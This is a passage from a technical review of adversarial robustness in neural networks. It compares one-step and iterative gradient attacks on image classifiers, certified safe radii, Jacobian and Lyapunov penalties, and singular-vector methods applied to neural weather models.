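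The choice of loss matters more. Attacks meant to change the label usually maximise the cross-entropy, so the predicted probabilities and the label determine u, rather than power iteration. In the two-input example, an l2 attack using the cross-entropy starts along (−0.949, 0.316) and keeps that direction until a hidden unit switches. It never turns towards the leading singular vector, (0.882, 0.472).

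This also explains why a single gradient can miss the leading right singular vector. One backward pass gives Jᵀu, which points along that vector only if u is the matching left singular vector, the direction of the output change that the right singular vector produces. In the example, this u is (0.957, 0.290), and a backward pass with it gives (2.87, 1.54), which points along the leading right singular vector (0.882, 0.472). However, finding this u normally takes several rounds of power iteration.

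Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training on one-step attacks gives little protection against iterative ones, but it can only be part of the reason. If a network with two classes is exactly linear, one step already finds the best perturbation for changing the label. The advantage of iterative attacks on two-class networks must therefore come from changes in the derivatives.

### How closely trained networks follow the theorem

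To test the approximate version, Roth and colleagues trained four copies of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, one had a penalty on the largest singular value of J at each training image, and one had a penalty on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. They also trained a larger residual network with several of these methods.

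The attacks took ten steps and used the cross-entropy, with an l2 limit of 1.75 or an l-infinity limit of 8/255. These were the smallest limits at which almost every attack on the ordinary network succeeded. Without an attack, the ordinary network classified 93.5% of images correctly, and the network trained on l2 attacks classified 83.6% correctly. The strength of each penalty was chosen to give roughly the same accuracy as adversarial training.

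They computed Jacobians for the last hidden layer at 200 test images, along with all the singular values and vectors. They estimated each Jacobian by running randomly perturbed inputs through the network with its hidden units held fixed, then fitting a linear map to the outputs. They used this method because measuring one input coordinate at a time had been numerically unstable. Computing the Jacobians with backward passes would avoid this instability.

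The perturbations aligned most closely with the leading singular vectors. In a separate test on 2,000 images, their alignment with the leading vector fell as the perturbations grew, regardless of how the network was trained. The Jacobian at the original image therefore predicts small iterative perturbations better than large ones.

The distance over which the linear forecast held depended strongly on how the network was trained. Roth and colleagues compared the forecast with the actual hidden-layer output at increasing distances, in both random and adversarial directions. The forecast was good over the full distance of 1.75 for the adversarially trained network and the one with a penalty on J. For the ordinary network, the error was much larger, and large singular values appeared close to the image. The one-step direction is therefore least reliable over these distances for ordinary networks,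 which are also the easiest to attack.

However, a more linear hidden layer doesn't guarantee a stable loss gradient. In Durgule's later experiment on clothing images, the gradient changed direction much faster in the more robust of two adversarially trained networks.

The penalty on J made the network about as resistant to attack as adversarial training did, which supports the link between the two methods. The penalty on the weight matrices hardly changed the singular values of J and added little robustness. This second penalty limits the product of the layers' largest singular values, which is an upper bound on the largest singular value of J and can be far above it at real images.

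### An early benchmark

In 2018, Balda and colleagues compared one-step and iterative attacks on two MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks. At a range of l-infinity limits, they measured the fooling ratio, which is the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the network to misclassify. Their one-step attacks were the fast gradient sign method, an attack that lowers the margin, and a version of the margin attack that takes less computation and lowers only the predicted class's score. The iterative attacks were PGD, DeepFool with at most 50 steps, and a version of the margin attack that divides ε into equal steps and recomputes the gradient before each one.

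The iterative attacks generally had higher fooling ratios, but on one network from each dataset the gap was not always significant. Among the one-step attacks, lowering the margin worked better than the fast gradient sign method, and the version that needs less computation was competitive with it. The divided margin attack also did better than DeepFool, though the comparison slightly favours the margin attack because it uses the whole size limit, while DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

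They also compared two estimates of the average distance to the decision boundary. The linear estimate is the margin divided by the l1 norm of its gradient, and the other is the size of DeepFool's perturbation:

| Network | Linear estimate | DeepFool's estimate | Limit at which DeepFool fools over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.164 |
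| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

For the small fully connected network, the two estimates nearly agree, but for the 40-layer DenseNet, DeepFool's is three times as large. The columns are not strictly comparable, because Balda and colleagues divide DeepFool's perturbation by the largest absolute pixel value in the image. The division can only raise DeepFool's figure, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but it shouldn't account for a factor of three, because most photographs contain some pixels close to 1.

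Part of the gap may come from DeepFool overestimating the distance. In the two-input example, the linear estimate under l-infinity is 0.375, DeepFool's perturbation has size 0.625, and the true distance is 0.5. If something similar happens in the DenseNet, its true average distance lies between the two figures. All three measures rank the four networks in the same order, so the linear estimate may be more useful for comparing networks than for measuring the distance to the boundary.

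### Current practice

PGD is still the standard benchmark for evaluating defences (*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, 2025), but the number of steps has grown. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual recommendation as 1,000 or more steps per image. Attacking one ImageNet classifier this way took 29 million steps in total, even though the attack stopped on each image as soon as the label changed.

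Most successful attacks need only a few of these steps. Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 classifiers designed to resist perturbations, using a step size of ε/4. Among the images whose labels changed, the median number of steps was two or three for every classifier, and three for an ordinary ResNet-50. Nearly all the computation went into images on which the attack failed, because the attack can't identify those images in advance and a few labels change only after many steps.

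When PGD fails to fool the classifier on an image, it often falls into a cycle like the one in the two-input example. With a fixed step size and no randomness, PGD always makes the same move from the same point, so once it returns to an earlier point, it can only repeat the points it has already visited. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack when this happens. This reduced the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet classifiers and by more than 95% on four of seven CIFAR classifiers, without changing the measured accuracy. On two other CIFAR-100 classifiers, the reduction was less than 2% because cycles rarely formed within 1,000 steps.

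A single attack can still miss weaknesses, so RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, uses several. PGD alone gave accuracies within one percentage point of RobustBench's on all but one of the ImageNet classifiers, but on CIFAR-100 the difference reached about seven points.

Doldo and colleagues also compared PGD with Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size and uses momentum. PGD was the stronger attack on five of the seven CIFAR classifiers, in three cases by about 11 points, and Auto-PGD was slightly stronger on the other two. Such large gaps are surprising because Auto-PGD was designed to improve on PGD. However, it used only the cross-entropy loss in this test. It makes sense to run the attack that needs less computation first, then use others on the images that are still classified correctly.

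### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training needs new perturbations for every batch of images, so researchers have tried to make them in a single step. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) count two forward and two backward passes per batch for one-step training, compared with 11 of each for ten-step training. But one-step training often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the one-step attack but loses almost all resistance to iterative attacks. This can happen within a single pass through the training data.

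The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, where each attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255:

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One-step | 83.8% | 69.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SORA | 79.9% | 53.7% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| Ten-step | 79.4% | 54.4% | 50.6% | 46.2% |

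Under the one-step attack alone, the one-step-trained network looks like the most robust of the four, but iterative attacks defeat it as completely as they do the ordinary network. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a one-step-trained network even classified attacked images more accurately (88.2%) than the original ones (36.6%).

Teymourian and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. Along the one-step direction, the loss first rises and then falls, sometimes to below its starting value. Training at one fixed perturbation size lowers the loss at that distance without lowering it closer to the image. The full step therefore skips the region where the loss is high, but an iterative attack can find it.

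Testing one-step perturbations of several sizes can reveal the problem. In a nearly linear network, a larger perturbation in the same direction would do more damage. But a CIFAR-10 network trained with one-step attacks had an accuracy of 38.2% at a size of 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Finding the full weakness requires changing the direction as well as shortening the step, since PGD reduced accuracy to 0.2% at 3/255.

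The angle between successive gradients gives another warning. If g is the gradient of the loss at the starting point and H is its matrix of second derivatives, the gradient after a small step αv is about g + αHv. The part of αHv perpendicular to g turns the gradient, so

1 − cosine ≈ ½ (α ‖(Hv)⊥‖ / ‖g‖)²,

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to g. In one training run, this cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under the one-step and iterative attacks visibly diverged. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the check adds almost nothing to the cost. For a network that is already trained, it takes one extra forward and backward pass.

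The same two gradients also show how far to step. Let p = sign(g), and let g′ be the gradient after a trial step αp. If the loss is quadratic along p and curves downwards, it peaks at a step size of

α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖1).

The paper's training method, SORA, is based on this formula. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, averages the gradient ratio over earlier batches, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the result.

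On CIFAR-10 this gave no advantage over N-FGSM, a simpler method that adds stronger random noise before the step. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were 43.8% and 44.0%. On the medical images of PathMNIST, where N-FGSM overfitted, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy and N-FGSM kept 1.9%. Ten-step training reached 50.7% on the same images, so SORA was still much less robust than ten-step training.

One-step attacks have a different weakness when the limit applies to the number of pixels changed. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist these sparse perturbations. Under a group of strong attacks that could change 20 pixels, classifiers trained with one-step attacks had 0.0% accuracy, and those trained with 20-step attacks had 36.2%. With a different training loss, the accuracies were 31.0% and 61.7%.

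Zhong and colleagues also took one-step perturbations against a one-step-trained network and scaled them down by various factors. Accuracy was 77.5% on the original images and never fell below 69% under the scaled perturbations, whereas the strong attacks reduced it to zero. The researchers conclude that the one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, which no choice of step size could correct. A sparse attack changes a few pixels by large amounts, so the derivatives at the original image may no longer show which pixel to change next.

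### When one step is enough

If a forward pass confirms that a one-step perturbation changes the label, we have shown that the network is not robust to perturbations of that size. An iterative attack could only add a smaller or more damaging example. One step is often enough for an ordinary image classifier. In the table above, it reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 6.7%.

One step is also enough to estimate the worst effect of perturbations, such as sensor errors, that are small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate. Recomputing the derivatives within that range gives nearly the same direction.

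When a one-step perturbation fails to change the label, a larger test is necessary. A reasonable one is about ten steps of PGD with the same size limit, starting from the original input and from several random points. If the lowest margin PGD reaches is close to the one-step margin, the result supports the original direction. If it is much lower, the original direction is no longer the most sensitive one for perturbations of that size.

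A claim that a network resists attack needs more evidence, such as an attack with hundreds of steps and another that uses no gradients, because gradient masking can make both one-step and iterative attacks fail on a vulnerable network. Iteration is necessary from the start for networks trained on one-step attacks, for sparse perturbations, and when the exact distance to the decision boundary matters, although even DeepFool gives only an upper limit on that distance.

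## What the direction says about local robustness

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because another perturbation of the same size might work. Local robustness is a claim about every perturbation up to a given size, so it needs a proof. The Jacobian at the input can supply that proof only if we also know how much the derivatives change nearby.

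### Sensitivity, estimated distance and safe radius

Sensitivity here means the largest singular value of J. The estimated distance is the margin divided by the length of its gradient, which is the perturbation size at which the linear approximation reaches the boundary. A safe radius is one within which we have proved that no perturbation changes the label. Unlike a safe radius, the estimated distance can exceed the true distance to the boundary.

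The table gives all of these for four inputs to the two-input network, using Euclidean length. The network assigns the first two inputs to class 1 and the last two to class 2.

| Input | Sensitivity | Margin | Estimated distance | Safe radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 3.26 | 24 | 7.59 | 7.59 | 10.51 |
| (1, 0.5) | 3.26 | 1.5 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 3.16 | 0.3 | 0.212 | 0.095 | 0.158 |
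| (−0.1, 0) | 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.316 | 0.411 |

The network's sensitivity is at its maximum at (10, 5), but the boundary is more than 10 units away. At (−0.1, 0) both hidden units are off, so J is zero and very small perturbations have no effect. But the boundary is only 0.411 away from this point, closer than it is to (1, 0.5).

Sensitivity can also change while the decision boundary and labels stay the same. Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the leading singular value at (1, 0.5) from 3.26 to 326, and adding 100·x1 to both logits raises it to about 144. Dividing the margin by its gradient removes both effects, since the factor of 100 cancels and the shared term drops out of the margin.

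The estimated distance is still wrong when the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. At (0.3, 0.4) the second hidden unit is off, and the margin falls by at most 1.41 per unit of length. On the other side of the line x1 = x2, that unit is on, and the margin can fall by 3.16 per unit. The nearest boundary point, (0.45, 0.35), is on that steeper side, so the estimate is 34% too large.

### What turns an estimate into a guarantee

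Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replace the gradient at the input with the steepest gradient anywhere in a ball around it. Let y be the predicted class, j a rival and R the radius of the ball. Any perturbation that changes the label from y to j must then have a size of at least

min { R, (zy − zj) / max ‖∇zy − ∇zj‖q },

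where the maximum covers the whole ball and lq is again the dual norm. The safe radius is the smallest of these values over all rivals. We can choose whichever R makes it largest.

The proof follows the lead zy − zj along the straight line from x to x + d. Over each short piece of the line, the lead can fall by at most the piece's length times the norm of the local gradient. The total drop is therefore at most ‖d‖ times the largest gradient norm on the line. If this bound is less than the lead at x, the predicted class stays ahead of the rival. The limit R appears because we have a gradient bound only inside the ball.

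In the two-input example, the margin gradient has length √10 where both hidden units are on, and it is shorter everywhere else. At (1, 0.5) the safe radius is therefore 1.5/√10 = 0.474, which equals the estimated distance because the gradient has its maximum length there. At (0.3, 0.4) the same calculation gives 0.3/√10 = 0.095, less than half the estimate. The theorem assumes a smooth network, but the argument also works for ReLU networks if the maximum includes every activation region that the ball touches.

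Proving that the whole ball lies in one activation region also gives a guarantee. The region around (1, 0.5) extends at least 0.354 in every direction. Within that distance the gradient is constant, so the margin can fall by at most 0.354 · √10 = 1.118, from 1.5 to 0.382. That radius is therefore safe too, though smaller than the gradient bound's. The difference matters more in trained networks, whose activation regions are usually tiny.

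Finding the steepest gradient in a ball is hard for a large network, but an upper bound on it is enough to guarantee a safe radius. Hein and Andriushchenko derive one for networks with a single hidden layer. If a hidden unit has weights u, a perturbation of length R can change its input by at most R‖u‖, which limits the range of its slope. The squared length of the margin gradient is a sum over pairs of hidden units. To bound it, Hein and Andriushchenko use the largest possible slopes for pairs that add to the sum and the smallest for pairs that subtract from it. The bound may be too high, because there may be no single input that produces all these slopes, but this only makes the safe radius shorter.

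Hein and Andriushchenko tested their local bound on networks with 1,024 hidden units and a smooth approximation of the ReLU, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also computed a cruder bound that covers the whole input space, using the largest singular value of the first weight matrix and the output weights. On average, the cruder bound gave a radius between 13% and 69% of the local one, depending on the dataset and training method. They expected the cruder approach to be useless for deep networks. The local bound could in principle cover more layers, but the computation grows quickly because nearly every path through the network must be handled separately.

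### Why sampling the gradient does not certify

CLEVER, a robustness score introduced in 2018, avoids this computation by measuring the gradient at many random points in the ball. It records the largest gradient norm in each of many batches of samples, fits a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima, and takes the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of the largest gradient norm in the ball. The score is the margin divided by this estimate.

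The largest sampled gradient cannot exceed the true maximum and may be far below it, which makes the estimated radius too large. Extrapolation corrects this only if the samples contain some evidence of the steeper gradients, and in high dimensions they may contain none.

To see why, we can add 782 inputs that the two-input network ignores, giving it as many inputs as a handwritten digit image has pixels. We then sample from a ball centred at (0.3, 0.4), with all the new inputs at zero, whose radius is the estimated distance, 0.212. The line x1 = x2 is now a hyperplane, and its distance from the centre is a third of the radius. At most (1 − 1/9)^392 of the ball lies beyond it, which is less than 1 part in 10²⁰.

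In practice, every sample will come from the shallow side and give a gradient of length 1.41. Because these lengths don't vary, the fit can't extrapolate to a larger one, and the score is 0.212. The true distance is still 0.158, and an attacker needs to move only that far in the right direction. The score is therefore an estimate, even with a million samples. It can still be more informative than the gradient at x alone when the gradient varies smoothly through the ball.

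### Proofs for deeper networks

Dedicated programs can now prove local robustness for networks with several layers. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It bounds the network's outputs above and below by linear functions of the input. If the bounds are too loose to determine whether the network is robust, it splits the problem into cases and bounds the outputs again in each.

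Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used this program to test how much certified robustness depends on the random seed used in training. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and tried to prove each network's robustness at 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image. At an l-infinity limit of 0.007, the program certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points.

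An image without a proof may still be robust, since the program may have run out of time. This probably happened with most of these images, because ordinary MNIST networks usually withstand much larger perturbations, as DeepFool's results in Balda and colleagues' benchmark showed. The variation therefore probably reflects how easy each network is to verify more than how robust it is.

Le and Cao found that this variation exceeded the improvements of up to 9.85 points reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because those papers propose ways to raise certified robustness, while Le and Cao used ordinary training, whose results may vary more. On a second dataset, photographs of possible frost on Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

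A computed proof also depends on accurate arithmetic. Le and Cao cite a benchmark of rounding errors on which verification programs gave wrong verdicts 3% of the time.

### Where in the input space a network is most sensitive

So far we have looked at sensitivity at single inputs. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped it across the input space. In the study of dynamical systems, a Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby starting points move apart. For a network, depth takes the place of time. If σ1(x) is the leading singular value of the Jacobian from the input to layer L, the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

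λ(x) = (1/L) ln σ1(x).

λ is positive when some perturbation grows through the layers and negative when all perturbations shrink. Dividing by L helps compare networks of different depths. Within one network, λ ranks inputs in the same order as the singular value.

Storm and colleagues first trained fully connected networks with tanh activations on points in a plane, where a circle separated the two classes. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent formed a ridge of high values along the decision boundary. With enough layers, the leading right singular vector was perpendicular to the ridge, so the most sensitive direction pointed straight across the boundary. As depth increased, the singular value on the ridge levelled off. They explain that the network only has to amplify differences enough to change its output by about 1 over the gap between neighbouring training points of different classes.

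The ridge faded as the layers became wider, and the singular value approached the same number at every input. A wide network can map the inputs into a space with so many dimensions that the output layer alone can separate the classes. To test this explanation, the weights of two hidden layers were left random and only the output weights were trained. The classification error fell as the layers became wider, as expected.

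The MNIST network had 16 hidden layers of 20 units each and an accuracy of 98.88%. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often. Their predictions were also more uncertain, as measured by the entropy of the average prediction of ten networks trained from different starting weights. This suggests that a large exponent could serve as a warning that a prediction may be unreliable.

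Local sensitivity is less useful as a measure of robustness. Storm and colleagues followed an attack that turned a 9 into a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose near the boundary and then fell again, so its low value at the original image did not indicate the steeper region ahead. Not all networks have such ridges. In the two-input example, much of the boundary runs through the region where both hidden units are on, and the singular value is 3.26 on both sides.

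The exponent also leaves out the output layer, so its ridges may not line up exactly with the decision boundary. Kuehn and Wöhrer found this mismatch in neural ODEs with two inputs, which had similar ridges.

### When a small perturbation must exist

Proving that a radius is safe requires an upper bound on the gradient throughout a ball, whereas a lower bound proves that an adversarial example exists. Daniely and Mehalel use a lower bound in this way for convolutional networks with random weights and two classes, where the sign of a single output determines the label.

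Suppose the output is at most a in absolute value and its gradient at the input has length at least C. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Its length then stays above 2C/3 throughout that ball. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least

(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than enough to change its sign. Daniely and Mehalel prove that all three conditions hold with high probability. The last is the hardest to establish. It holds for large images because the gradient spreads over so many entries that no single one dominates. A further argument shows that one gradient step also works, with a probability of at least 95%.

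The required distance does not grow with image size, so no proof could establish a safe radius much larger than that distance for such a network.

The theorem applies only when the number of layers is fixed and the layers do not widen much from one to the next. The activation function must also have a bounded second derivative. This excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it. Training changes the weights, so for a trained network we would have to check the three conditions directly.

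### A bound from the margin and the singular value

*Neural Expansion* (2026) proposes a lower limit on the size of any perturbation that changes the label:

‖d‖2 ≥ (m − δ) / (√K ‖W‖ σ1).

Here m is the margin, K is the number of classes, and ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of the output weights. σ1 is the leading singular value of the Jacobian for the last hidden layer, and δ is an upper bound on the error of the linear forecast, summed over all the logits. The radius increases with the margin and decreases with the sensitivity, as it should.

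For the two-input example at (1, 0.5), ‖W‖ is 2.303 and σ1 is √2. The forecast is exact within 0.354 of the input, so δ is zero there. The formula gives a radius of 1.5/(√2 · 2.303 · √2) = 0.326, which is a valid safe radius because it is less than 0.354.

For a trained network, the formula gives a guarantee only if the value of δ holds for every perturbation in the ball. Finding such a value is about as hard as bounding the gradient throughout the ball. *Neural Expansion* assumes that one exists but does not compute it, and without it the formula is another estimate of the distance.

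The paper's evidence that the forecast error is small is a test on an MNIST network, which measures how far one can move along each singular vector before the cosine between the predicted and actual outputs falls below 0.95. This test is too lenient because both outputs include the original output, which may be much larger than the change. In the two-input example, the margin-lowering step of length 0.474 gives a predicted output of (2.3, 2.3) and an actual output of (2.4, 2.2). The cosine between them is 0.999, but the forecast puts the input on the boundary when the true margin is still 0.2. Directions with small singular values pass the test most easily because the output hardly changes along them.

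The formula is also looser than necessary. If the logits change by a vector of length s, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2 · s, so √2 could replace √K. With 1,000 classes, this would make the radius about 22 times larger.

The experiments support a link between the singular vectors and attacks. The five leading right singular vectors often accounted for 80% to 95% of the loss gradient, but only 20% to 40% of the difference between two natural images. Some concentration of the gradient in these vectors is expected, because the chain rule multiplies each component of the gradient by its singular value. The concentration still helps explain how an adversarial perturbation can be so much smaller than the difference between two natural images.

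### Penalising the Jacobian during training

If high sensitivity makes a network vulnerable, training it to be less sensitive should make it harder to attack. A fair test needs a strong iterative attack, because a weak one may fail even if the network isn't robust. It also has to measure robustness separately from sensitivity, since a network can reduce its Jacobian by scaling down its logits without moving its decision boundary.

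Jakubovitz and Giryes, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, took trained networks and continued training them with an added penalty. The penalty was the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They then ran DeepFool and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image. The table gives the average of this ratio, with accuracy on unperturbed images:

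| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ratio | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.012 |
| Adversarial | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.012 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.014 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.021 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.034 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.060 |

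The Jacobian penalty increased the required perturbation by two thirds on MNIST and almost tripled it on CIFAR-10, with little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, the average norm of the Jacobian changed by a larger factor, falling from 0.14 to 0.03. If the linear estimate of the distance is roughly right, the margins must have shrunk too, so much of the reduction in sensitivity was probably just a change of scale.

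The main weakness is the choice of attacks. Besides DeepFool, Jakubovitz and Giryes used the one-step fast gradient sign method and an attack that changes one pixel at a time, but not PGD. Their adversarial training was also a weak comparison, since it hardly changed the ratio on CIFAR-10.

Roth and colleagues' penalty on the largest singular value is better evidence, because it protected against ten-step attacks about as well as adversarial training did.

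The cross-Lipschitz penalty in the table comes from Hein and Andriushchenko. It adds up the squared lengths of the differences between all pairs of logit gradients. If gk is the gradient of logit k, this sum equals

2K‖J‖F² − 2‖Σ gk‖²,

where ‖J‖F is the Frobenius norm. The second term removes the part of the gradients that all the logits share, which can't change the label. In theory this makes it the better target, yet it did worse than the Jacobian penalty in the table. The strength of each penalty may have mattered more than its form.

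On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty increased both the proven safe radius and the size of the perturbation an attack needed. This is strong evidence that sensitivity matters, because the proven radius does not depend on how well an attack works. But these networks had only one hidden layer, and their proven radius did not increase significantly on CIFAR-10. For a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, an attack needed a perturbation two to three times as large with the penalty as with weight decay or dropout. However, this gain in robustness was not proven, and the penalty made training ten times slower and slightly reduced accuracy.

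### Penalising Fisher information or Lyapunov exponents

Shen and colleagues wanted to reduce the top eigenvalue of G, the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. To make the penalty practical, they replaced G with the smaller Fisher information matrix with respect to the predicted probabilities, and added its trace, Σ 1/pᵢ, to the loss. This term discourages very small probabilities, much like label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less confident targets. It does not penalise sensitivity directly, because it contains no derivatives with respect to the input.

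On MNIST, the average l-infinity perturbation that PGD needed rose from 0.073 to 0.110, while accuracy stayed near 99%. The increases for l2 attacks are harder to interpret. The reported size for the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 0.00145 to 0.00204, but these numbers are far too small to be Euclidean lengths and are probably mean squared differences per pixel. If so, the Euclidean length rose by only about 19%.

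Other results suggest gradient masking. With perturbations of length 6, the one-step spectral attack, which follows the top eigenvector of G, fooled the defended network on fewer than 10% of images. Other one-step attacks of that size fooled a network trained with nearly the same penalty on more than 60% of images. So adversarial examples existed for most images, but the spectral attack failed to find them. The experiment shows a moderate gain against PGD, but it can't show that lower input sensitivity caused the gain.

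Kuehn and Wöhrer penalise the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent of a neural ODE whenever it exceeds a threshold. They trained two small networks, with depth running from 0 to 10, to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. When the penalty covered the whole depth, the first network's exponents fell almost everywhere, but its classifications hardly changed because the output layer, which the penalty does not cover, compensated for the smaller differences between its inputs.

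Limiting the penalty to the early layers, up to depth 2 in one network and depth 6 in the other, had more effect. In both networks, the band of inputs with a predicted probability near 50% became wider, and the ridge of high exponents became less sharp. This version also takes less computation, because the work of differentiating the penalty grows with the square of the depth it covers.

Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the early penalty improves adversarial robustness, but they ran no attacks and report no accuracy on perturbed inputs. A wider band of uncertain predictions means fewer confident mistakes near the boundary, but the boundary may be no further from the data. Because there are only two inputs, they could have measured that distance directly on a fine grid, before and after adding the penalty.

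## Uses in weather, scientific and language models

The same calculation works for networks that don't output class labels, but we have to choose the output measure and the norm more carefully. A weather model produces maps of temperature and wind. We can maximise the size of the change in all of them, or choose one number, such as the pressure over one city, and compute its gradient. Inputs with different physical units need a norm that makes them comparable. A language model's input is text, which can't change by a small amount, so we differentiate with respect to the numbers that represent each word.

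### Fast-growing errors in weather forecasts

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, called the initial conditions. Some errors in this estimate fade as the forecast runs, while others grow. The leading right singular vector of the forecast's Jacobian with respect to the initial conditions gives the small error that grows most over the forecast period, and the corresponding singular value is the growth factor. Since the 1990s, forecasters have used leading singular vectors to choose starting points for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different initial conditions.

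They often measure size by total energy, which combines wind and temperature. Suppose that the squared size of a perturbation d is dᵀE d, where E is a positive definite matrix of weights. With w = E^(1/2) d, this becomes the ordinary squared length of w. The problem is then to find the leading singular vector w of

E^(1/2) J E^(−1/2),

and the initial error is d = E^(−1/2) w.

Meteorologists call the program that computes J v the tangent-linear model and the program that computes Jᵀu the adjoint model. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) points out that these programs compute the two Jacobian products of automatic differentiation. Writing and maintaining both programs takes a lot of work for a physics-based model, but standard software supplies them for a neural network.

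### The Arnoldi method on Pangu-Weather

Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, avoid both programs and use only ordinary forecasts. They tested their method on the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. In its basic form, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a random perturbation q of length 1.
2. Run the model on x + hq, where h sets the perturbation size. Subtract the forecast from x and divide by h, which gives approximately J q.
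3. Remove the part of the result that lies along earlier perturbations, and rescale the rest to get the next q. Record the removed components and the length of the rest in a small matrix H.
4. After enough rounds, compute the singular vectors of H and use their entries to combine the stored perturbations.

This method runs perturbed inputs through the network, unlike power iteration with derivatives. It also requires the input and output to contain the same variables, because each output change becomes a new input change.

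Leaving out Jᵀ can make the method miss the most sensitive direction, as the two-input example shows. Its Jacobian has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), so multiplying the starting vector (1, 0) by J gives (3, 0). This adds no new direction, so the method stops with a gain of 3 instead of 3.257. Any starting vector that is not an eigenvector of J would give the exact answer, because two vectors then span the plane. In a weather model, however, the stored perturbations span only a tiny part of the input space. Repeated multiplication by J also tends to produce the patterns that errors turn into, which may differ from the patterns that grow fastest.

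Winkler and Denhard perturbed temperature and wind north of 35 degrees, about 13 million values. They ran eight perturbed forecasts at a time for 12 rounds, giving 96 directions. The amplitude h was 500, but it was spread over so many values that each changed only slightly. They repeated the calculation every day from December 2024 to February 2025.

The computed perturbations grew from the first day of the forecast, whereas random perturbations shrank sharply in the first 24 hours and took about four days to regain their original size. This is good evidence that the method finds growing errors. However, the different singular vectors grew at similar rates, which Winkler and Denhard attribute to the small number of directions.

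They judged the patterns dynamically meaningful. The temperature changes were concentrated near the surface, and the wind changes mostly in the jet streams. In a global run, the perturbations faded from the tropics and gathered in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. Random perturbations developed similar structures after about 48 hours, as we would expect if the method partly finds the patterns that errors turn into. Computing singular vectors of the same network with automatic differentiation would show how much faster the optimal initial error can grow.

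A neural network's singular vectors, even if computed exactly, describe how errors grow in the network, which can differ from how they grow in the atmosphere. Winkler and Denhard cite earlier work showing that errors in Pangu-Weather grow at a rate that does not depend on their initial size, whereas a physics-based model strongly amplifies very small errors.

### Tracing a forecast back to observations

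GraphDOP, a network from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns directly from satellite and ground observations. Laloyaux and colleagues used backward passes to find which observations most affected a chosen forecast value, without running the network on perturbed inputs.

One test used the 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean. Early in training, the forecast depended only weakly on the satellite measurements. After 50,000 training steps, the sensitivities formed a clear pattern and were strongest west of the island. This makes physical sense, because strong westerly winds carry weather to the island.

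Another test used a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022. For a 24-hour forecast of surface pressure in Ireland, the most important humidity measurements were slightly to the west, near the storm. For 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts, they were further west, around the low-pressure systems present on those earlier days. Laloyaux and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to track weather systems, but call their more detailed physical explanation speculative.

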